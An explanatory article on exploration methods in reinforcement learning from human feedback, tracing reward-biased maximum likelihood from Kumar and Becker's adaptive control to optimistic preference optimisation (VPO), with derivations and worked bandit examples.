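# Optimism and reward biasing as exploration methods in reinforcement learning from human feedback

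## Why does learning from human preferences need exploration?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and then, usually, on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In RLHF, which comes next, the model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Over many thousands of these choices, the model shifts toward the kind of answer people pick.

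The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The prompt, x, is the question or instruction, and the response, y, is the text the model produces. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives every possible response a probability π(y|x). Training starts from a policy called the reference model, π_ref. Much of the theory treats a whole response as one action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. The learner receives a prompt, picks one of many actions, and gets feedback only on that action.

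This last condition requires exploration. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) points out that a model can use human feedback only on responses it has generated. Because the space of possible responses is vast, the model may never generate an excellent one, and then raters have no chance to prefer it.

Exploration matters a good deal because judging a response is easier than writing one. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind imagine a model that generates millions or billions of ideas, one of them ingenious. A person who could not have thought of that idea may still recognise it, so enough feedback could help the model surpass the people who rate it, provided one of them sees the idea.

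### The online loop and the fixed dataset

In each round of online RLHF, the current policy, π_t, produces two responses to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a person or a larger model standing in for one. The learner adds the pair and the rater's choice to the dataset, refits its reward estimate to all the data collected so far, and updates the policy to favor responses with a high estimated reward. The updated policy then produces the next pair.

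Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons before any of this updating happens, usually on responses from the reference model, and the dataset never changes afterwards. The tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) explains that fixed data is a problem in general because the policy that gathered it differs from the best policy, so actions that the best policy relies on may be rare or missing. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) draws the same conclusion for language models, where offline methods remain limited to behaviour that the reference model and its data already support well.

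*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, compared offline, periodic and online schedules for gathering preference data, using a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. The offline version gathered every comparison on the starting model's responses. The periodic version stopped after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, retrained from the starting point on all the data so far, and used the resulting policy to gather the next batches. The online version updated the reward model and policy after each batch of 64. With the same number of comparisons, the periodic and online versions did much better than the offline one. The best method, which also chose pairs using an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. That result combines the gain from sampling from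 an updated policy with the gain from choosing pairs deliberately. It also still needs checking with people, because a model derived from Gemini 1.5 Pro played the rater throughout.

### From comparisons to a training loss

To turn verdicts into a reward, nearly everyone in this field assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference:

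P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A lead of 1 means winning about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Fitting the reward means choosing the r under which the observed verdicts are most likely, or equivalently the r that minimises the negative log-likelihood, where y₊ is the winner and y₋ the loser of each pair in the dataset D:

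ℓ(r, D) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If two responses to a prompt have rewards 1 and 3, then rewards of 101 and 103 would predict exactly the same preferences, as would any other pair in which the second reward is higher by two. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, no matter how much data is collected.

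The second ingredient is what the policy should do with a reward once it has one. Simply maximising it would be reckless, since the estimate is only any good near the responses that raters have judged. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model:

J(r, π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]

The first average is over prompts and over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π, and it equals zero only when the two policies agree. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β allows large departures from π_ref. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the standard reasons for the penalty, which are that it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few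 high-scoring answers. The penalty conflicts with exploration because it also keeps the policy close to the responses it already produces.

The best policy for this objective has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Put the definition of KL into J, so that everything sits under one average over responses from π:

J(r, π) = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −β · E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

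The expression in the inner denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it need not add up to one. Let Z(x) be its total, the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y, and divide by it:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of this new distribution the objective becomes

J(r, π) = β · E[log Z(x)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_r(·|x))]

The policy π appears only in the last term, which is never positive and is zero exactly when π equals π_r, so π_r is the optimal policy. It reweights the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of reward over β. Its regularised value, the optimum J*(r), is β times the average of log Z(x).

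Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible text, which nobody can do. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. Take logarithms in the formula for π_r and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is a constant of just the kind that comparisons cannot detect, and it cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry likelihood. What remains contains only policies, and minimising it over π is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

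L_DPO(π) = −Σ log σ(β log(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − β log(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)))

DPO has no separate reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger update when the policy currently ranks the pair incorrectly. Online DPO runs this training inside the loop above, using new pairs each round.

The loss includes only responses that raters have judged. The probability of an unjudged response can still drift, because the network shares its parameters across all responses and the probabilities must add up to one, but no term in the loss rewards an increase.

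### A response that turns up once in ten thousand samples

A learner exploits what it has learned when it produces the responses with the highest estimated reward, and explores when it produces responses of uncertain value to find out how good they are. A learner with a limited number of comparisons has to divide them between exploitation and exploration.

The simplest approach is to do nothing deliberate to explore, which Dwaracherla and colleagues call passive exploration. The system samples both responses from the current language model, and any variety comes from the randomness of sampling. In 2024 they reported that RLHF systems typically worked this way. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the early online methods the same way and adds that most later ones attach an exploratory bonus to a DPO-style loss.

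An invented example shows the weakness. For one frequently repeated prompt, the reference model produces a good response with reward 1 once in ten thousand samples, and all other responses have reward 0. The closed-form optimal policy gives the good response a weight of 0.0001 × exp(1/β), against 0.9999 for all the others combined. With β = 1, the policy produces the good response about three times in ten thousand, so finding it gains little. With β = 0.1, the policy produces it 69% of the time, and with β = 0.05, almost always.

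A passive learner draws two samples per comparison. If its policy produces the good response once in ten thousand samples, the learner has an 18% chance of having seen it after 1,000 comparisons and needs about 15,000 comparisons to raise that chance to 95%. Until the good response appears, every comparison is between ordinary responses of equal reward, so wins and losses even out and the policy stays roughly the same, as does its rate of producing the good response.

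Seeing the response once may not be enough either. Even with a reward lead of 1, it loses 27% of its comparisons. If it loses its only comparison, the best fit to the data gives it the lowest reward the model can express, and the next policy produces it even more rarely than the reference model did. A few more comparisons would correct the mistake, but they are now less likely to occur.

Discovery is easier in real training than in this example because what a model learns on one prompt carries over to similar ones. In the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, every prompt was different, so the model had many chances to find a good kind of response. Passive exploration is also adequate when the reference model is already decent. If it had produced the good response once in twenty samples, a hundred comparisons of two responses each would have shown it about ten times. Passive exploration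 may be inadequate when the good responses are both rare and much better than the rest, and β is small enough for finding them to matter. For this setting, Xie and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of comparisons that online DPO can need.

### Counting the cost

Two measures of a learner's performance recur throughout the theory. Regret adds up the value lost in every round of learning. If r is the true reward and π_t the policy in round t, then after T rounds

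Regret(T) = Σ [J*(r) − J(r, π_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T

In the invented case with β = 0.05, J*(r) is about 0.54, while the reference model's value is close to zero. A learner that never finds the good response loses about 0.54 each round, so its regret grows linearly. Good exploration methods guarantee that regret grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds, T, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero, halving each time T quadruples.

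Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a method needs before it can return a policy whose value is within a chosen distance ε of J*(r). Chi and colleagues note that, in reinforcement learning generally, a regret bound converts readily into a sample complexity bound, and square-root regret gives a requirement that grows like 1/ε². Which measure matters more depends on who sees the bad responses. Regret counts every poor answer given during learning, so it suits a chatbot that learns from its users. When paid raters compare drafts, a poor draft uses up one label and harms nobody, so sample complexity better reflects the cost of training.

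### Why a hopeful guess corrects itself

Whether a mistake like the one in the invented case gets corrected depends on its direction. If the reward model underrates a response, the policy avoids it, so no new data arrive to correct the error. If the model overrates a response, the policy produces it and raters judge it, which provides evidence of the error.

An optimistic learner acts as if the most favourable reward function still compatible with the data were true. Suppose it has seen a hundred comparisons, all between ordinary responses. A reward of 1 for an unseen response fits those data as well as a reward of −1 does. The optimistic learner assumes the reward is 1, and its policy starts producing the response. If the guess is right, the response wins most of its comparisons and the learner has found a better response. If the true reward is −1, the response loses about 73% of the time,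 whereas it would win 73% of the time if the guess were right. After ten comparisons, in a typical run, the results are about a hundred times more likely under the true value than under the guess. The favourable reward function is then no longer compatible with the data, and the learner tries something else.

This argument depends on three conditions. First, the true reward must be among the functions that the learner considers. Second, the two responses in a pair must differ, because comparing a response with a copy of itself gives the learner no information; Xie and colleagues draw one of the two from the reference model. Third, when a response loses a comparison, the learner must also lower its estimates for similar responses. There are far more possible texts than anyone could compare, most of them gibberish, and a learner that was optimistic about each one separately would never finish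 testing them.

One of two practical ways to be optimistic is to measure how uncertain the reward estimate is. In bandit problems, the classical method is to use an upper confidence bound, which adds a margin to each action's estimated reward and picks the action with the highest total. The margin is wider for actions with less data. This method is hard to apply to language models. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) stress in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that confidence intervals are difficult to build for any large neural network, and especially for one the size of a language model. Dwaracherla and colleagues estimate uncertainty more loosely, from the spread among the many plausible rewards that their reward model can return for the same response.

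The other way is to bias the fit, which avoids the measurement. Cen and colleagues subtract a multiple of J*(r) from the negative log-likelihood ℓ(r, D), so that among reward functions that explain the verdicts about equally well, the fit favours one with a high optimal value. They first have to fix the undetermined constant, a step called centring, because otherwise raising every reward by 100 would raise J*(r) by 100 without changing the likelihood. They credit the basic idea to work that goes back to a 1982 paper by Kumar and Becker.

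## How does biasing an estimate toward high reward make a learner explore?

Kumar and Becker worked in adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with running a system while learning how it behaves. In each state, the controller picks an action and collects a reward, and the system moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the action. This setting is called a Markov decision process. The controller has a set of candidate models, each specifying all these probabilities, but it does not know which one is true.

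In 1974 Mandl studied certainty equivalence, the obvious approach. At each step the controller finds the maximum-likelihood estimate, the candidate that makes its observations so far most probable. It then takes the action that would be best if that candidate were true. Like passive exploration with a language model, this method never chooses an action in order to learn.

### A wrong model that fits its own data

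Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, showed that when the set of candidate models is finite, the estimate settles on one model. That model gives the correct probabilities for the actions the controller takes while relying on it, but it may be wrong about every other action. Control theorists call this closed-loop identification, because the data cover only the system's behavior under this controller.

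An invented example shows how a controller can get stuck on the worse option. A machine has a low and a high setting, and each run either works or fails. The low setting is known to work 60% of the time. The controller has two candidate models of the high setting, one with a success rate of 40% and one with 90%, and the 90% model is true. It tries the high setting three times and gets two failures. That result is 16 times as likely under the 40% model, so the controller switches to the low setting. Both models make the same predictions about the low setting, so further runs there never change the 16 to 1 ratio, and the controller keeps averaging 0.3 fewer successes per run than it would on the high setting. The chance of two or more failures in three tries is only about 3%, but even one failure would have slightly favored the 40% model.

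The failure seen in machines with two settings also occurs in linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard model for problems such as flight control. *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998) describes how a least-squares estimate in these systems converges, with positive probability, to a false model whose policy has a worse long-run cost. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) attributes this to the fixed policy, which may not excite the system in every direction the learner needs to observe.

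Mandl proved that certainty equivalence finds the best policy if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state, because then any action the controller takes will distinguish between them. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* that even a bandit with two actions violates this condition, since trying one action gives no information about the other.

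### Why the error goes only one way

Kumar and Becker noticed that the limiting estimate can understate the best achievable reward but cannot overstate it. Let J(θ, π) be the long-run average reward of policy π if model θ is true, and let J\*(θ) be the highest value any policy can reach under θ. Write θ₀ for the true model, θ̂ for the model on which the estimate settles, and π̂ for the policy that is optimal under θ̂. Then

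J\*(θ̂) = J(θ̂, π̂) = J(θ₀, π̂) ≤ J\*(θ₀)

The first equality holds because π̂ is optimal for θ̂. The second follows from closed-loop identification. The two models give the same probabilities for everything that happens under π̂, so π̂ earns the same average reward in both. The inequality holds because no policy can earn more than the optimal average reward in the true system. In the machine example, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.9.

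The opposite mistake corrects itself, just as overrating a response does. A controller that wrongly accepted the 90% model would use the high setting and soon see it fail more often than the model predicted.

### Adding the reward to the likelihood

Since the errors that persist are all on the low side, the remedy is a push toward the high side. Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, proposed such a controller. In the notation of later papers, it chooses the model that maximises

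log L_t(θ) + α(t) · J\*(θ)

where L_t(θ) is the likelihood of the first t observations under θ. This is reward-biased maximum likelihood. The controller then follows the policy that is optimal for the chosen model, exactly as in certainty equivalence, and never takes an action at random. The bias strength α(t) has to satisfy two conditions: it must grow without bound, and α(t)/t must go to zero.

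The machine example illustrates each condition. The 90% model has an optimal value of 0.9 and the 40% model has 0.6, so the bias gives the 90% model an advantage of 0.3 · α(t). After the two early failures, that model trails by log 16, or about 2.77, in log-likelihood. A constant α of 5 gives an advantage of only 1.5, so the controller stays with the low setting forever. With α(t) = √t, the advantage passes 2.77 at run 86. The controller then tries the high setting again, which works nine times in ten, and soon the evidence alone favours the 90% model.

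If α(t) grew as fast as t, the bias would never stop reducing reward. Suppose that the 40% model is true and α(t) = t. The bias adds 0.3 per run in favour of the 90% model, while each run on the high setting subtracts about 0.75 on average. The two balance only if the controller uses the high setting, which is the inferior one here, in about 40% of all runs. With α(t) = √t, the same arithmetic gives about 40 such runs in the first 10,000, and the proportion keeps falling.

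The general convergence argument has the same two parts. Any model θ whose optimal value is below that of the true model θ₀ may fit the data better than θ₀ by chance, but only by a limited amount. The likelihood ratio L_t(θ)/L_t(θ₀) has an expected value of at most one at all times, so by a standard inequality, the probability that it ever exceeds 100 is at most 1%. The log-likelihood advantage of θ therefore stays finite, while the bias against it, α(t) · [J\*(θ₀) − J\*(θ)], grows without limit. Eventually the biased score of θ falls below that of θ₀ and stays there. With finitely many candidates, the controller eventually stops choosing models whose optimal value is too low, so J\*(θ̂) ≥ J\*(θ₀) from then on.

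For the other half, suppose the controller keeps returning to a model that mispredicts the results of its own policy. That model's log-likelihood falls below the true model's by an amount proportional to t. The bias can offset at most α(t) times the range of possible rewards, which grows more slowly than t, so the controller cannot keep choosing that model. Closed-loop identification therefore still holds, and the earlier chain still gives J\*(θ̂) ≤ J\*(θ₀). The two inequalities together give J\*(θ̂) = J\*(θ₀), so π̂ earns the best possible average reward. The model may still be wrong in other respects, as long as it correctly predicts what happens under π̂ and how much the best policy can earn.

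*Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) notes that the result applies only to models that the controller chooses in a positive fraction of rounds, and that it assumes irreducibility, meaning roughly that the system can always get from any state to any other. An infinite set of candidate models also needs a different proof, because a limit on how far each model can lead by luck does not limit the largest lead among infinitely many of them. Later work extended the method to general parameter sets, linear and nonlinear systems, and continuous-time diffusions.

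### The bias as a bonus for rarely tried actions

In a bandit the reward bias reduces to a simple formula. Bandit papers call the actions arms and each use of an arm a pull. Suppose that arm i pays a random reward with unknown mean θ_i and variance 1, following a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. After N_i pulls with an average reward of m_i, the log-likelihood is −½ N_i (θ_i − m_i)² summed over the arms, plus a constant. The best policy always pulls the best arm, so J\*(θ) is the largest θ_i. The learner therefore maximises

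−½ Σ N_j (θ_j − m_j)² + α · max_i θ_i

The order of the two maximisations does not matter. So fix an arm i to receive the bias, find the best θ for that choice, and compare the arms afterwards. The means of the other arms stay at their observed averages. For arm i, setting the derivative to zero gives

−N_i (θ_i − m_i) + α = 0, so θ_i = m_i + α/N_i

Putting this back into the objective gives α · m_i + α²/N_i − α²/(2N_i). Dividing by α, which is the same for every arm, leaves the index

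m_i + α/(2N_i)

and the learner pulls the arm with the highest index. The bias raises the estimated mean by α/N_i, but the index rises by only half as much, because the raised estimate fits the data less well. Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*, derive indices of this kind for a broad family of reward distributions, including success-or-failure rewards, for which Becker and Kumar had found one in 1981.

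Suppose that arm A has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls and arm B has averaged 0.5 over four. With α = 2, A's index is 0.6 + 2/200 = 0.61 and B's is 0.5 + 2/8 = 0.75, so the learner pulls B. This is sensible because the standard error of B's average is 0.5, which makes a deficit of 0.1 weak evidence that B is worse. The learner favors B whenever α is above 0.1/0.12, or about 0.83. If B's average stays at 0.5 and α stays at 2, the learner pulls B six more times before A's index is higher.

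The index meets both of Kumar and Becker's conditions. While the learner neglects an arm, N_i stays fixed, so the arm's bonus grows with α(t). If the learner pulls an arm in most rounds, N_i is close to t, so the bonus vanishes.

In the classical upper-confidence-bound index, m_i + √(2 log t / N_i), the bonus shrinks only with the square root of N_i. After the 104 pulls above, the bonus is 0.30 for A and 1.52 for B, a ratio of 5 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 under the reward bias for any α. The reward bias therefore concentrates exploration more on the least-tried arms, although how much it explores overall depends on α. If B's average stayed at 0.5, the upper-confidence-bound rule would pull it more than 50 further times before returning to A.

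### What the regret bounds require

Kumar and Becker proved only that the average reward over an infinite run is optimal. A learner can meet that standard even if it chooses poorly for a very long time at the start. Later papers therefore bound the regret after T rounds.

Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, for a fixed bandit with one best arm, the best achievable regret grows as a constant times log T, much more slowly than the square root of T. Square-root bounds are for a harder standard, where the guarantee must hold however close the arms are to each other. Xi Liu and colleagues prove that the reward bias reaches the logarithmic rate when α(t) = C log t. For Gaussian rewards with variance σ², they require C to be at least 256σ²/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best mean and the second best. A learner does not normally know Δ, so they also give a version that estimates it as it learns.

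The constant in this theorem is far too large to be realistic in practice. The Gaussian simulation had ten arms, with means between 0.41 and 0.67, a gap of 0.01 and a variance of 1. For these values, the theorem requires C to be at least 25,600 and bounds regret after 100,000 rounds at about 5.3 million. Pulling the worst arm every time would give a regret of only 26,000. The simulations used a much weaker bias, with C capped at √(log t), which had reached about 3.4 by the final round. Averaged over 100 trials, this bias matched and often slightly beat the best of fourteen other methods, and it took far less computing time than the methods closest to it on regret. The theorem establishes the logarithmic form, but the evidence for a usable value of α comes from the simulations.

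In this setting, pulling one arm gives no information about the others. In a linear bandit, every arm has a known list of features, x, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights shared by all arms, so each pull also gives information about similar arms. The index of Hung and colleagues is the predicted reward plus ½ α(t) · xᵀV⁻¹x, where the matrix V summarises the features of all past pulls. The term xᵀV⁻¹x is large when there is little data in the direction of x. If each arm has a single feature of its own, this term is 1/N_i, apart from a small correction for regularisation, and the index reduces to the earlier one.

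Regret provably grows at most like √T · log T when α(t) = √t. The bound has one term that falls as α grows, because a weak bias explores too little, and one that rises with α, because a strong bias wastes pulls. With α(t) = √t, both terms are √T up to logarithmic factors. The result needs no gap between the arms and lets the features change arbitrarily from round to round, but it requires the reward to be truly linear in the features and the noise to have thin tails. The best upper-confidence-bound method for linear bandits has the same rate, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either method, but reward biasing had clearly lower regret in the simulations.

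Mete and colleagues return to Markov decision processes and prove a regret bound of order log T under stronger assumptions. The learner must know in advance which moves between states are impossible and a lower bound on the probability of every other move. Every state must be reachable from every other in finite expected time under every policy. The value of α again depends on a gap, this time between the best and second-best policies. The bound also grows with the fifth power of the number of states, so it is informative only for small systems.

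In *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Hung and Hsieh (2022) prove regret of about √T for neural networks. Their proof covers very wide networks, which behave almost linearly in their parameters during training. The bias must not push the parameters so far that the linear approximation fails, which puts another limit on α. One of their algorithms runs gradient ascent separately for each arm in every round, which is feasible for a short list of arms but not for every text a language model might produce.

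### Maximize to Explore

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, put the method in a general form that does not need a separate fit for each action. The learner has a class of hypotheses f, which may be neural networks. Each f has a loss L(f), which measures how badly it fits the data so far, and an optimal value J\*(f), which is what the best policy would earn if f were true. Before each episode the learner picks the f that maximises

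α · J\*(f) − L(f)

and uses the resulting policy to gather more data. (The paper puts a weight η on the loss, which is the same as α = 1/η.) If L is the negative log-likelihood, this is the criterion of reward-biased maximum likelihood. Because J\*(f) is itself a maximum over policies, the learner can adjust f and the policy together, by gradient methods, in a single maximisation. As α goes to zero, the method becomes ordinary fitting followed by greedy action.

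Zhihan Liu and colleagues say that Kumar and Becker's algorithm, unlike theirs, estimates the model and optimises the policy in separate steps. The more important difference is that Liu and colleagues prove a regret bound that holds after a finite number of episodes and for very general classes of functions.

The core of the proof is short. Let f₀ be the true hypothesis, f_k the one chosen in episode k, and π_k its optimal policy. Since f_k maximises the criterion, it scores at least as high as f₀, and rearranging gives

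J\*(f₀) − J\*(f_k) ≤ [L(f₀) − L(f_k)] / α

So f_k can understate the achievable reward only to the extent that it fits the data better than the truth does. The loss of value in episode k splits into two parts:

J\*(f₀) − J(f₀, π_k) = [J\*(f₀) − J\*(f_k)] + [J\*(f_k) − J(f₀, π_k)]

The first part is the understatement just bounded. The second is the amount by which f_k overstates its own policy's reward. Let E_k be the total expected error of f_k on the data from earlier episodes. With high probability, and ignoring constants, the first part is at most (c − E_k)/α, where c is roughly the logarithm of the number of hypotheses and accounts for hypotheses that fit the data by chance. A larger E_k lowers this bound and can make it negative.

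To control the second part, the proof assumes that a hypothesis that fits past data well cannot keep being badly wrong about the next policy chosen with it. A number d, the generalised eluder coefficient, measures how far this holds. Over K episodes, the overstatements add up to at most the sum of the E_k divided by α, plus a term of about α · d, plus a smaller remainder. The errors E_k cancel between the two parts, leaving a bound of order K · c/α + α · d. The first term falls as α grows and the second rises. Choosing α of order √(K · c/d) balances them and gives regret of order √(K · c · d).

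This bound is useful only if d is small. For a bandit with unrelated arms, d is roughly the number of arms, and for a linear bandit it is roughly the number of features. For a language model, the bound would mean little unless the model could learn about many responses from a judgment of one. The theorem also assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class and that the learner finds the exact maximum in every episode, which training a deep network does not guarantee. However, Zhihan Liu and colleagues tested approximate versions with deep networks on simulated robots with sparse rewards, and those versions consistently outperformed the standard algorithms they were based on.

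### A penalty in place of a confidence set

The more traditional optimistic method first builds a confidence set, which contains every model whose negative log-likelihood is within γ of the best fit's, and then searches the set for the model with the highest J\*. For a single Gaussian arm, the set contains every mean θ with ½N(θ − m)² ≤ γ, and the highest of these is m + √(2γ/N). With γ = log t, this is the upper-confidence-bound index.

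Mete, Singh and Kumar (2022), in *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, describe the reward bias as the penalty version of this constrained search. The learner penalises every model for poor fit, with weight 1/α, instead of excluding models outside the set. Suppose θ_α maximises α · J\*(θ) + log L_t(θ). Any other model that fitted the data at least as well and had a higher J\* would have a higher total, which contradicts the choice of θ_α. So θ_α has the highest J\* in the confidence set of all models that fit at least as well as it does.

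However, the size of that set depends on the data. For one Gaussian arm, the bias moves the estimate by α/N, which corresponds to γ = α²/(2N). In the earlier example with α = 2, γ is 0.5 for arm B and 0.02 for arm A, whereas the upper-confidence-bound rule uses log 104, or about 4.6, for both. No single α gives both arms the same γ. This is why Zhihan Liu and colleagues say that their objective is not the Lagrangian dual of the confidence-set problem. The dual would adjust the weight to the data until the solution was on the edge of the chosen set, but their method sets the weight in advance.

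With a confidence set, the learner can choose γ so that the true model lies inside the set with, say, 95% probability. Whenever it does, the most favourable model in the set has a value at least as high as the true one. The reward bias, with its fixed weight, gives no such guarantee in any single round. Suppose B's true mean is 1.2, which is 1.4 standard errors above its average and so quite possible. The bias with α = 2 raises the estimate only to 1.0, which is 0.2 too low. The inequality from the proof of *Maximize to Explore* still limits this shortfall, here to at most 0.24.

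In return, the learner needs no confidence set and can train on one objective with ordinary gradient methods, provided it can evaluate J\*.

The two forms of optimism can also behave very differently on the same problem. Mete, Singh and Kumar simulated several linear systems, including the flight control of a Boeing 747 and of an unmanned aircraft. They compared the plain reward bias, the confidence-set method, and a combination that applies the bias but only considers models inside the confidence set. The combination and the confidence-set method chose models that were far apart within the set, and the combination had much lower regret, mainly because the confidence-set method often failed to stabilise the system. The plain bias did as well as the combination. Kumar also co-authored the studies above on bandits, linear bandits and Markov decision processes, so none of these studies is an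 independent test of his method. The proof of √T regret, up to logarithmic factors, covered only the combination and relied on the confidence set. In 2022 it was still not known whether the plain bias achieves the same rate in these systems.

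## How is the reward bias applied when the data are comparisons?

In an ordinary bandit, the learner sees a numerical reward after every pull, so raising all its estimated means by 100 would contradict the rewards it had observed. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward, so a learner that sees only comparisons could raise every estimate by 100 and still fit its data equally well.

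As a result, the method of Kumar and Becker fails if a learner applies it to comparisons unchanged. The biased fit would choose the reward function that minimises

ℓ(r, D) − α · J\*(r)

Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves ℓ and the optimal policy unchanged but raises J\*(r) by the average of c(x). Increasing c(x) therefore lowers the criterion without limit.

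Capping the rewards would produce a minimum, but that minimum would be useless. Suppose no reward may exceed 1 and there are no data yet. J\*(r) is then highest when every response has a reward of 1. The optimal policy for this flat reward is the reference model, so the learner would explore no more than without the bias.

The constant can affect the choice between beliefs. In a small example with β = 1, the reference model gives a common response with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. One belief is that the rare response is better by 2. With rewards of 0 for the common response and 2 for the rare one, J\* is log(0.9 + 0.1 · e²), or 0.494. The opposite belief is that the rare response is worse by 2. It can be represented by rewards of 0 and −2, which give J\* = −0.090, or by rewards of 2 and 0, which give J\* = 1.910. These two versions predict the same verdicts because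 they differ only by a constant, but the first has a lower J\* than the 0.494 of the original belief and the second has a higher one.

### Centring the reward

Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), the method of Cen and colleagues, removes the ambiguity by considering only reward functions that satisfy

E_cal[r(x, y)] = 0

Here E_cal is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from a fixed distribution π_cal, which Cen and colleagues call the calibration policy. The condition doesn't limit what raters may prefer, because any reward function meets it once its average is subtracted. They add that any other constant would work as well as zero. The condition constrains only the average over all prompts, so a learner can still raise all the rewards on one prompt by 5 and lower them by 5 on another, equally frequent one. This is harmless because it changes neither ℓ nor J\*.

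In the example, let π_cal be the reference model. Under the belief that the rare response is better, the centred rewards are −0.2 for the common response and 1.8 for the rare one, which gives J\* = 0.294. Under the belief that it is worse, they are 0.2 and −1.8, which gives J\* = 0.110. With no data, both beliefs fit equally well, so the bias selects the first, which has the higher J\*. The optimal policy under the first belief produces the rare response 45% of the time, compared with 1.5% under the second, so comparisons would soon test that belief.

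A larger α lets the bias outweigh more evidence, because the bias gives the more favourable belief an advantage of 0.184 · α. If these two beliefs are the only candidates, each comparison that the rare response loses shifts the log-likelihood by 2 toward the belief that it is worse. A response that is truly better by 2 still loses its first comparison 12% of the time, and after that loss the learner keeps the favourable belief only if α is above about 10.8.

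### One extra term in the DPO loss

J\*(r) equals β times the average of log Z(x), and nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model. Centring solves this problem as well, starting from the formula behind DPO:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

This holds for every response separately, so it also holds on average, whatever distribution the responses come from. Averaging both sides over prompts and over responses from π_cal gives

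E_cal[r(x, y)] = β · E_cal[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] + β · E[log Z(x)]

The left side is zero because the reward is centred, and the last term on the right is J\*(r). Therefore

J\*(r) = −β · E_cal[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

The middle lines of the published derivation omit a factor of β, but the final formula is correct, as the example confirms. Under the belief that the rare response is better, π_r gives the two responses probabilities of 0.549 and 0.451. The average is 0.9 · log(0.549/0.9) + 0.1 · log(0.451/0.1), which is −0.294, so J\* is 0.294 as before.

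Putting this formula into the biased fit, and writing ℓ as the DPO loss, gives

L_VPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + αβ · E_cal[log π(y|x)]

The log π_ref term drops out because it does not depend on π. The centring condition also drops out, and the search can run over all policies, because every policy π is optimal for some centred reward, namely β log(π/π_ref) minus its average under π_cal. To estimate the extra term, the learner samples responses from π_cal and computes their log-probabilities under the current policy, which is easy with a language model.

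Minimising this loss lowers the probability of the responses that π_cal typically produces. The extra term equals −αβ · KL(π_cal ‖ π) plus a constant, so Chi and colleagues describe this as pushing the policy away from π_cal. If π_cal is the reference model, J\*(r) equals β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). The bias then favours reward functions whose optimal policy is far from the reference model, where distance is averaged over the reference model's responses.

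### A bonus without a measure of uncertainty

The extra term includes no comparison count or confidence interval, so its value for a given policy does not change as data arrive. Only the likelihood changes, and it constrains the rewards where there are data, leaving the bias to shift the rest.

If the rare response has won 73 of 100 comparisons with the common one, the unbiased fit gives it a lead of about 1. With α = 5, the bias raises that lead by about 0.035. If it has won 730 of 1,000, the bias raises the lead by about 0.003. The shift is roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, as α/N_i was for a bandit arm.

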